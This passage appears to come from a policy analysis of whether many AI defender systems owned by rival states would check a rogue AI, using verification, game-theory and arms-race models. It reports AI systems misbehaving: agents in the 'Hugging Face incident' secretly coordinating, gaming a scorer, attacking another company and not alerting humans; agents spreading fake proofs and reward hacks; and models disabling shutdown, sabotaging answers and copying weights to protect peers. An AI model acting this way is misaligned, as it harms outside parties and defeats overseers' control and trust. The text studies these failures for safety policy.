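If an inspection finds nothing, B can be 85 per cent sure of its rival's restraint when v, the chance of detecting a hidden attack capability, is 0.6, and 96 per cent sure when v is 0.9. In the assurance game with a decisive first strike, an owner had to be 5/6 sure of its rival's restraint before it would hold back. B reaches that level if 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3(1 − v)) is at least 5/6, which requires v to be at least about 0.53. An inspection could therefore miss almost half of all hidden attack capabilities and still give B enough confidence to hold back.

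Much depends on how suspicious B was to begin with.

| B's trust before the inspection | Lowest v that raises it to 5/6 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.91 |

Several weak methods can combine into a good inspection. Three methods that each catch 25 per cent of violations would together catch 58 per cent if they fail independently. But as Baker and colleagues point out, a cheat will look for the weakest point. If inspectors would expose 90 per cent of violations in declared data centres but only 30 per cent in hidden ones, A would use a hidden one. B should then assume that v is 0.3, and a clean result would raise B's trust in A only to 77 per cent.

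The calculation also assumes that innocent owners always pass. Any capable defender has attacking skills, so inspectors have to look instead for things a purely defensive owner wouldn't need, such as a stock of unreported software flaws or stolen passwords to B's ministries. Even then they may misread what they find. If 30 per cent of innocent owners fail and v is 0.6, a clean result raises B's trust only to 80 per cent. A failed inspection lowers it to 54 per cent, so B would still think the owner more likely innocent than guilty.

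### A clean result goes out of date

Once the inspectors leave, A may be able to change the defender within minutes by removing a filter, adding passwords or loading another model. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month that a purely defensive A acquires an attack capability. Even after an excellent inspection, with v at 0.9, B's trust falls from 96 to 82 per cent in three months, which is below 5/6. If v is 0.6, trust falls below 5/6 after one month.

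One reply is to keep inspectors on site all the time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who see only a finished model could not have caught that summer's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered another company's systems. The problem arose much earlier in development. A state's defensive AI would need at least as much watching, since the state may keep changing it for as long as it is in use.

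Chips could do much of this checking by reporting the defender's code every few minutes, so B would quickly learn of any unapproved change. Baker and colleagues also consider hardware that blocks any use the parties have forbidden. This hardware would enforce an agreement as well as check it, which makes it more dangerous, because whoever controlled it might be able to switch off another country's AI. The researchers therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

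A defender also has to change often for innocent reasons. If a rogue system switches to a new method of attack, A may have to change its defender's code several times a day. If B has to approve each update first, the update may arrive too late. If A can update first and show B afterwards, B will sometimes not know what A is running. As a compromise, A could change the defender's model freely but keep a fixed list of the networks it can reach. That would reassure B somewhat, although a more skilful model might break out of those limits.

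Monitoring is also less useful if B has no time to react to an alarm. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) presents a model of two rivals in which a state has to watch its rival more closely the faster the rival could secretly arm and the more the rival would gain by doing so. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar power, because warships are large and easy to distinguish from civilian ships. A defender is closer to a cyber weapon than to a warship, and A might use it before B's officials had met to discuss the alarm.

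### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman try to explain why states so rarely agree to limit their arms, although both sides could save money that way. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, insufficient because a state can open itself to inspection. In their model, if inspections did not affect who would win a war, the two sides could always reach an agreement, and it would never require perfect monitoring.

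Inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war. An agreement needs inspections close enough to expose cheating, but not so close that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Suppose B needs v to be at least 0.53, but by the time inspectors have seen enough to raise v to 0.4, they also know how to disable A's defender. A then has good reason to refuse the inspection B needs, even if it isn't cheating.

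Iraq was in a similar position in the 1990s. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the outside world, and that failure contributed to the 2003 war. Baker and colleagues say states could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, but Iraq's example is a reason to be careful with that presumption.

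Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in both the interwar period and the Cold War. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which their spies could monitor without inspections. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and agreed to inspections in the rare cases where both thought the risk was mild.

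The trade-off is likely to be severe for AI defenders, because inspectors couldn't examine one closely without learning which intrusions it notices, which it misses and perhaps which flaws in A's networks are still open. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verifying an agreement not to build superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and stand apart from the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked under those conditions before. Their argument doesn't apply to defenders, which have to work inside banks, hospitals and power stations to protect them.

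Harack proposes using programs as inspectors. A's chips produce commitments as the defender works. Later, A takes the original data to a secure data centre that both sides oversee, where the commitments confirm that A has not replaced it. B's tests run on the data there, and only the result leaves the centre. This protects A's secrets, and B can keep its tests secret too, so that A cannot train the defender to pass them. Both sides can read every line of a program beforehand to make sure that it keeps nothing, whereas a human inspector would remember what he saw.

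This would ease the trade-off considerably if the data centre were secure against both governments. It is still a proposal, and Harack expects a robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. If B could run enough tests, the passes and failures might also show it where A's defender was weak, so the parties would have to limit both the number of tests and what each one could report.

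Neutral inspectors could do some of the work that programs cannot, such as looking for undeclared machines. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military purposes. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's methods one by one with possible methods for AI. A might accept neutral inspectors more readily than B's officials, but it would still have to worry that some were spying for B. Inspecting AI would also be harder than inspecting nuclear programs, because states produce the material for nuclear weapons slowly, in a few large plants, whereas A could copy a model to another building very quickly.

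B can accept a weaker inspection if it has less to lose by trusting A wrongly. Suppose better repairs at home, which B can start without A's permission, raise B's payoff for being caught unarmed from −4 to −2. Its trust threshold then falls from 5/6 to 3/4, and the lowest acceptable v falls from 0.53 to 0.22. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less under the higher limit.

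### The pledges and accord of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators much the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic began with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) details Apollo's terms, which are stricter than METR's at Anthropic.

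| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Offices, equipment and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
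| Publication | No veto over findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

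Outsiders can find real problems even with limited access. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaving agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Other reviews depend more heavily on what the company provides. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. That can work well if the company wants the reviewer to find the truth, but B could not assume that A wants this.

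Some evaluators also have other business with the companies. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

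The White House accord, which President Trump and six American technology companies signed on 29 September, is broader but less demanding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four parts: controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits.

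The companies have also had time to put it into practice. On 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The promised controls include monitoring to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

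If these audits showed that a model almost never left its assigned task, A's foreign rival, B, would have less reason to fear an accidental attack. But Apollo is investigating whether models secretly work against their developers, so a perfectly obedient defender would pass, and B would still have to worry about what A might order it to do.

B would also have to trust evaluators chosen by American companies, and it might not be able to see the evidence for their conclusions. These evaluators study the companies' models and safeguards, but B needs to know what the American government does with its own copies. Even friendly governments have had trouble getting access. tomsmilton writes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. The United States and China agreed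 in September to hold talks on AI, where they could discuss checks of their own. To rely on such checks, B would need to help choose the evaluators, and they would need access to the agency that runs A's defender. Neither the companies' pledges nor the White House accord provides for this.

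## How the number of defenders and of rival owners cuts both ways

If B cannot inspect A's defender well enough to trust it, much depends on how many other defenders and owners there are. N is the number of defender systems in the world, and n is the number of rival owners with no common authority above them. One owner may run many defenders, so N can be large while n is small. The two numbers have different effects, but optimists about "many AI systems" rarely say which one they mean.

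### Ten defenders and one blind spot

Suppose each defender has a 30 per cent chance of catching a particular rogue system. If ten defenders work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 to the power of ten, or about 3 per cent, so the chance that at least one catches it is about 97 per cent. This is a strong argument for having many defenders, because the group can be reliable even if each member usually misses.

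Now suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that the rogue system uses a method that none of the ten can detect, and that otherwise they work independently as before. The chance that at least one catches it falls to 0.8 × 0.97, or 78 per cent, which is only slightly better than four fully independent defenders would manage. If c is the chance of a shared failure, the general formula is

(1 − c) × (1 − 0.7^N).

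The result never exceeds 1 − c, where c is the chance of a shared failure, however many defenders there are. Adding ninety defenders of the same kind to the original ten would raise the result from 78 to 80 per cent. Keeping the original ten but cutting the chance of a shared failure from 20 to 5 per cent would raise the result to 92 per cent.

Besides blinding defenders, a shared flaw could lead some of them to join the rogue system. In the balance condition, a defender that stays idle lowers f, the fraction of capability committed to the fight, but one that joins the rogue system also raises s, the rogue share. If m, the attacker's advantage, is 3 and f is 0.5, the defenders can beat a rogue side with up to 14.3 per cent of all capability, so a rogue side with 5 per cent should lose easily. If a tenth of everyone else's capability joins it, its share rises to 14.5 per cent and it wins.

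### Why systems trained alike fail alike

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they share any flaw left by training. Someone who finds a message that tricks one copy can send the same message to the rest. Different models from one company usually share training data, methods and safety training. Even rival companies train their models on much the same internet text and test them on many of the same problems.

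*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the effect by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Agreement beyond chance was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also higher between models that were individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models used as judges favoured models that resembled them, so a defender might be too lenient towards a rogue system descended from its own base model.

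Quiz mistakes are only a rough guide to whether defenders would miss the same intruder. *Correlated Errors* also acknowledges that some wrong answers are nearly right, and good models may converge on them for that reason. But if the trend holds for defenders, better ones will be less independent, which will cancel some of the benefit of improving them.

Defenders can also lose their independence by talking to one another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classified the failures of teams whose members each held private information. It found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, the others accepted this and stopped trying. One lead agent reported four separate outlets and no contradictions without opening any of them. If ten defenders repeat one defender's verdict,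 they provide only one check. Owners could avoid some of this by having each defender record its own verdict before it sees the others'.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a flaw in a program and asks it to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting that flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the given flaw, so many agents had impossible tasks, and some looked for ways to cheat.

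METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. On 8 July an agent worked out that it could leave messages for other agents in folder names on a server that supplied them all with software. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days. They soon learned how to calculate their flags, but they expected a scorer to read their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly to find out how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July one agent found a way to make the company's servers release files, and the share of agents on the board who joined the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. About 700 agents took part.

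Some agents on the board refused. METR describes one that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out entirely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions "some agents" that withdrew and others that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset under a research pretext, and the agent that had proposed it complied. METR thinks the agent that cast the veto probably joined the attack anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined.

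None of these agents told a human. METR searched its transcripts, which cover the vast majority of the agents on the board, and found between three and six agents that had considered doing so. Their reasons for not reporting included that it was not their task and that there was nobody to report to. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, and so informed the group carrying out the attack.

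If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent one-in-200 chance of alerting a person, the chance that none would do so would have been about 0.2 per cent. Their failure to alert anyone therefore probably had a shared cause. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a single unreleased research model, and almost all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar instructions and no obvious channel for complaints. OpenAI believes that their unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught agents to work together on shared tasks. The agents also influenced one another. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a third posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

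The 90 per cent figure comes from tests of one company's agents, so it doesn't measure the share of AI systems that would join a rogue one. According to OpenAI's technical report, the main model was a prototype that the company never meant to release, and both models ran without its usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The agents on the board were also an unusual group. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, though there is no reason to think they had all seen it and declined.

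These agents weren't defenders either, since nobody had told them to look for intruders. An optimist can fairly reply that a system with that job would have behaved differently. OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company improved the monitor after studying this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence than it sounds. Still, a separate system with its own task and someone to report to is a much more plausible check than the participating agents' own values.

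People also missed chances to stop the agents. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed messages between agents. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious scanning to an ExploitGym test using an earlier message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI's alarm about the July agents came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut them out.

The investigation itself suffered from shared blind spots. METR had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so its staff left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The reviewing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the reviewer did not make the deception clear. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated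 the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR saw no sign that its reviewers were lying but could not rule it out.

### Agents that report and agents that shield

AI agents with identical weights do not always behave the same way. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 71 unproved mathematical statements to 100 agents that all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. One agent found a hole in the program that checked the proofs. According to tbreak, fake solutions then spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems in 27 minutes. But some of the agents examined the fakes, warned others, boycotted the task and filed complaints, all without a tip from any person. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the agents opposing the cheats lacked the tools to counter them.

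This is more encouraging for the optimist than the Hugging Face attack, because at least part of the group resisted. It also supports the opponent's claim that stopping rogue systems takes power as well as good intentions, since agents that can only complain rely on others to act on their complaints.

Bad examples seem to spread easily among AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents running on six advanced models. In networks of agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the method, 34 per cent of agents cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem with no messages from others, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. Defenders that find a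 rogue system may therefore need to keep its methods away from other systems, which conflicts with the advice to share discoveries widely.

Whether an agent reports a cheat depends heavily on which model it runs. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked in teams with a cheating member and then wrote a final report. Anthropic's Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87 to 97 per cent of their reports, and the other models in 0 to 20 per cent. Telling agents to expect an auditor made little difference (31 per cent reported the cheat, compared with 29 per cent of those who expected none). *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* tested whether agents would report misconduct to outsiders, such as regulators, without being asked, and also found large differences between model families. Agents reported misconduct less often when their own task was more complex,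 which is discouraging because a real emergency would be complex.

Adding a model from a different family can help more than adding copies of the same one. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a cheat, ten independent copies give a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. A single agent from a family that reports 90 per cent of the time is more likely to report the cheat than all ten copies together. An owner can't know in advance which family will behave well against a new kind of rogue system, which is a good reason to run models from several families.

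Variety may not help if all the model families share the same fault. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, and found that all of them sometimes acted to protect another model. They put deliberate errors in their answers, disabled shutdown processes and copied the other model's weights elsewhere. The computer scientist Dawn Song, who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that nothing in the instructions mentioned protecting the other model. Some models assigned to grade another model inflated its scores only when they thought nobody was watching.

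These situations were staged, and every model doing this at least once does not show how often defenders would. But an owner that orders its defender to delete a rogue system is asking for something these models sometimes avoided doing, so it would be sensible to test defenders on that order before relying on them.

### Waiting for somebody else

Even if every defender is sound, their owners have to decide to use them. An owner that stops a rogue system reveals how its defender works, uses up software flaws it had kept secret, and may anger the government whose networks it enters, while everyone else benefits without giving up anything.

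The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). One volunteer is enough to help everybody, and all of them would rather somebody else volunteered. Suppose the benefit to each owner is 4 and the cost of acting is 1. An owner that acts is sure of 4 − 1, or 3. An owner that waits gets 4 unless all the others wait too, in which case it gets nothing. Let w be the probability that any one owner waits. With n owners, the chance that all the others wait is w^(n − 1), so waiting is worth 4 × (1 − w^(n − 1)) on average. In a stable outcome where all owners behave alike, acting and waiting must be equally attractive, which requires

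w^(n − 1) = 1/4.

The chance that nobody acts is w^n.

| Owners (n) | Chance that a given owner acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

As the number of owners grows, each relies more on the others to act, and this outweighs the benefit of having more possible volunteers. With a very large number of owners, the chance that nobody acts approaches 25 per cent, the ratio of cost to benefit. Failure is more likely still if several owners must act at once, as they would against copies of a rogue AI in a dozen countries.

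Real owners have options that the model leaves out, such as talking, agreeing on a rota, or paying the one that acts. They also differ in how much they have to lose. If A has ten times as much to lose as the others, everyone may expect A to act, and A may do so for that reason. Reducing the burden of acting helps too. With ten owners and a burden only a twentieth as large as the benefit, the chance that nobody acts falls below 4 per cent. An agreement that protected an owner from retaliation for deleting a confirmed rogue system would reduce that burden.

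In international politics, buck-passing means leaving other states to confront a common threat. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder, in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), linked it to whether leaders believe attack or defence has the advantage. In the 1930s leaders who remembered the trenches expected defence to hold, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that others would bear the burden of stopping Hitler. Before 1914 leaders expected attack to win quickly and thought they could not survive the loss of an ally. Christensen and Snyder compared them to prisoners on a chain gang, because they tied themselves to their allies so tightly that a quarrel in the Balkans dragged in all the great powers.

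Owners of defenders could make either mistake. If they believe their own networks are secure, they may let a rogue system spread among their neighbours until it is too strong for any of them. If they believe the first strike decides everything, then A's pursuit of a rogue system into B's network could draw B's allies into the conflict, and then A's. So an advantage for defence, which eases the security dilemma, can also make owners less willing to fight rogue systems together. Buck-passing does less damage if every owner's defences can stop the rogue system, because then nobody has to volunteer to fight it for the others.

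### Arms races with more than two owners

The English mathematician and pacifist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races with equations, which appeared after his death in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960). In his model three things change how heavily a state arms. Its rivals' arms push its own level up, the expense of its existing arms pulls the level down, and grievances or ambitions add a constant push. With n equal owners that all have arms level x, each owner's level changes at the rate

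k(n − 1)x − ax + g.

Here k is how strongly an owner reacts to each rival, a is its restraint, which grows with what it already spends, and g is the constant push. Arming settles when this rate reaches zero, at

x = g/(a − k(n − 1)),

and it can settle only if a is greater than k(n − 1). Otherwise the reactions to all the rivals together outweigh the restraint. With a = 1, k = 0.2 and g = 1, the number of owners makes an enormous difference.

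| Owners (n) | Level at which each settles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 or more | No limit |

Adding a fifth owner doubles everyone's arms, and adding a sixth starts an endless race, because each owner then has one more rival to fear. No owner in the table becomes more aggressive or fearful towards any particular rival.

Owners may ignore the share d of a rival's capability that they can see is harmless to them. Each rival then provokes a reaction of k(1 − d), and arming settles if

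a > k(1 − d)(n − 1).

With 11 owners and the same values as before, 1 must exceed 2 × (1 − d), so d must be above 0.5. With 21 owners, d must be above 0.75. A defender whose ambiguity is tolerable between two owners may therefore be too ambiguous among a dozen. Since hunting across borders is the task that rivals find hardest to tell from an attack, it also becomes the most dangerous task as the number of owners grows.

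### Whether fear adds up

Richardson's result depends on owners adding their fears together, as if all their rivals might attack at once. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964) that more powers should instead mean fewer escalating conflicts. They reasoned that a government has limited attention, so with ten rivals it can give each only a tenth on average, and a conflict needs some minimum of attention to escalate. More powers also have more kinds of dealings with one another, and two that quarrel over one matter may need each other's help on another.

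If k, the reaction to each rival, is inversely proportional to the number of rivals, k(n − 1) stays at 0.2 however many owners there are, and each owner's arming settles at 1.25. If k shrinks only with the square root of the number of rivals, arming settles with up to 25 owners and runs away with 26 or more.

Deutsch and Singer relied on officials' limited attention, but an owner can have AI systems watch all its rivals at once, so that limit may matter less. More rivals also make it harder to identify an anonymous attacker, which weakens deterrence. On the other hand, a patch that keeps out one intruder often keeps out others, so an owner with ten rivals does not need ten times the protection. Fears are most likely to add up where owners build separate means of retaliating against each rival, since a way into one rival's networks may be useless against another's.

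Kenneth Waltz was also concerned with attention but drew a different conclusion. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), and later in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that two great powers are safer than many. Each knows where the danger lies and that nobody else will deal with it. Each also relies mainly on its own strength, so it can withstand losing an ally. Waltz admitted that two such powers will watch each other intensely and overreact. He preferred this to the miscalculation he expected among many powers, because overreaction mostly wastes money and leads to limited wars.

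Waltz's main example was the Cold War, and nuclear weapons may be much of the reason the superpowers didn't go to war. His tolerance of overreaction is also less reassuring if a defender could disable a power grid before anyone could correct a mistake. Still, his argument about buck-passing fits the volunteer's dilemma well, in which someone is much more likely to volunteer when there are two owners than when there are ten.

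There can be many defenders without many owners. Two owners could each run five defenders trained on different data by different methods. N would then be 10 and n only 2, and if the ten defenders were truly independent, the chance of catching the rogue system in the earlier example would still be 97 per cent. Conversely, if ten owners all ran copies of one model, all ten would have reason to fear one another, but their defenders would share the same blind spots.

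More owners do help if one of them releases a harmful system on purpose, because that owner will order its own defenders to stand aside. If two owners split the ten defenders equally, five remain, with an 83 per cent chance of catching the system. If ten owners have one defender each, nine remain, and the chance rises to 96 per cent. So the best number of owners depends partly on whether one fears accidents more than deliberate attacks.

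### How many owners there are today

The American companies OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made five of the eight models in the peer-preservation experiments, and the Chinese developers of GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek made the other three. Companies under one government are not in anarchy with one another, so they count roughly as one owner, and n is about 2 for the strongest systems. Other governments depend largely on what American and Chinese companies will let them use, as Britain learned when the White House asked for British testers to wait. If the six companies were instead six rival owners, Richardson's example would put them exactly at the point where arming no longer settles at a stable level.

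The count is rough because it depends on governments using their authority. If the United States lets several private companies act in foreign networks, B has several sets of operators to watch and may not know whom each one answers to. Companies under one government can also leave the job to one another. In Diekmann's model with the same costs, six companies deciding independently all fail to act 19 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for two governments. A government can prevent this among its own companies by giving one of them the job and protecting it from lawsuits.

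Open-weight models raise n. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. The GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek versions in those experiments are all open-weight. Another government can download one, strip out its safeguards, train it further and connect it to its own tools without asking anyone. Nobody can take the published weights back, and rivals may not know who has a copy or what the owner has added to it.

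Suppose ten more governments build defenders on one open-weight model, and they alarm others as much as the original two do. With n at 12 and the same illustrative values, arming settles only if d is above about 0.55. The number of independent defenders rises by much less than ten, because the new systems inherit most of that model's flaws, so a rogue system that could evade one would have a good chance of evading them all.

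The ten would probably alarm others less than that, as long as the best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. They would also help, because A has less reason to send its defender into a country that can delete rogue copies itself. A small state that runs an open-weight model only to repair its own networks probably makes everyone safer.

That balance may soon change. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to become about as capable as the models that broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI is right, the number of owners able to mount such an attack will depend more on who has the chips to run an advanced model than on who can train one.

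## Whether an arms race among owners would weaken the check

An arms race among owners would produce more defenders, so an opponent of balance-of-power optimism has to explain how the race could help a rogue system win. Owners might keep their defenders back to guard against each other instead of using them against the rogue system. Developers might rush and take less care, so that more systems go rogue. Or one owner might mistake another's pursuit of a rogue system for an attack, and their defenders would fight each other.

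### Defenders held in reserve

If A and B fear each other, each will hold back some defenders in case the other attacks. That lowers f in the balance condition, the fraction of aligned capability that fights the rogue system. The defenders can beat a rogue side with up to f/(m + f) of all capability. With an attacker's advantage m of 3, that limit is 25 per cent if everyone takes part, but it falls to about 9 per cent if owners commit only 30 per cent of their capability. At that level of commitment, a rogue side with 10 per cent of all capability would win.

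Some of the capability that owners hold back still helps against rogue systems. A defender that watches A's power grid for B's intruders will also notice a rogue system there, though a tool that can only disable B's defender doesn't help. If each unit held in reserve contributes half as much as a unit used against rogue systems, the effective value of f is 0.65 and the limit is 18 per cent.

Optimists can also reply that a race builds defensive capacity. Suppose aligned systems have 95 units of capability, the rogue side has 5, and defenders need three units to beat each rogue unit. If every owner takes part, the defenders could beat about 32 rogue units. Now suppose a race triples aligned capability to 285 units, but mistrust leads owners to commit only 30 per cent of it. Those 85.5 units could beat 28.5, so the growth offsets most of the effect of mistrust. If capability had quadrupled,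 the defenders could beat 38, and the check would be stronger than before the race.

But rogue systems come from the same laboratories as defenders. If the rogue system is an escaped copy of one of the new models, its capability may triple too, from 5 units to 15. The defenders would still win, but the race would have cut their margin from more than six times the strength they needed to less than twice.

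So the reply succeeds if aligned capability grows faster than rogue capability, by enough to offset what owners hold back. It also depends on what owners build. Faster repairs help against any intruder, but rivalry could also push states towards autonomous agents that attack power grids and other essential services, as *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes. States might want such an agent partly because it could retaliate after an enemy had cut off the government that launched it. But an agent that can keep fighting without orders would be very hard to recall if it went wrong, and if it also copied itself widely, the race would have strengthened the rogue side.

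### How haste could produce more rogue systems

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of careless racing. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability between 0 and h and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the winner's care, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

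Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If one of n teams reduces its care by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/h. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth e times the level of care. On the other side, the team adds x to the risk of disaster whenever it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

care = h/(e × n),

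or at full care if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take less care when they have more rivals or hate them more. They take more care when h is large, because differences in ability then usually decide the race and cutting corners gains little.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when h is 2 and e is 1.

| What teams know about ability | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
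| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every row. With two teams, each increase in knowledge also makes it more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. This happens because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result.

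Both findings have exceptions. If teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer. Only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With h at 6 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. When both h and e are low, the race can be safer if everyone's ability is public than if each team knows only its own.

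In the model, when all abilities are public, the leader takes full care only if it is at least e ahead of the next team. But balance-of-power optimists want several systems of nearly equal strength, so that no single one can beat the rest, and such close competition makes each developer more careless. As Rendall and colleagues recount, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, instead wanted the United States to build a large lead and use part of it to work on safety, a position he took in 2024. That might reduce haste, but if the leader's system went rogue anyway, the others would be too weak to stop it.

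### Whether rivals should know each other's strength

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled a race between two states in which a better score only raises the chance of winning. They call the size of this effect the decisiveness of the race. They found that public knowledge of both sides' abilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

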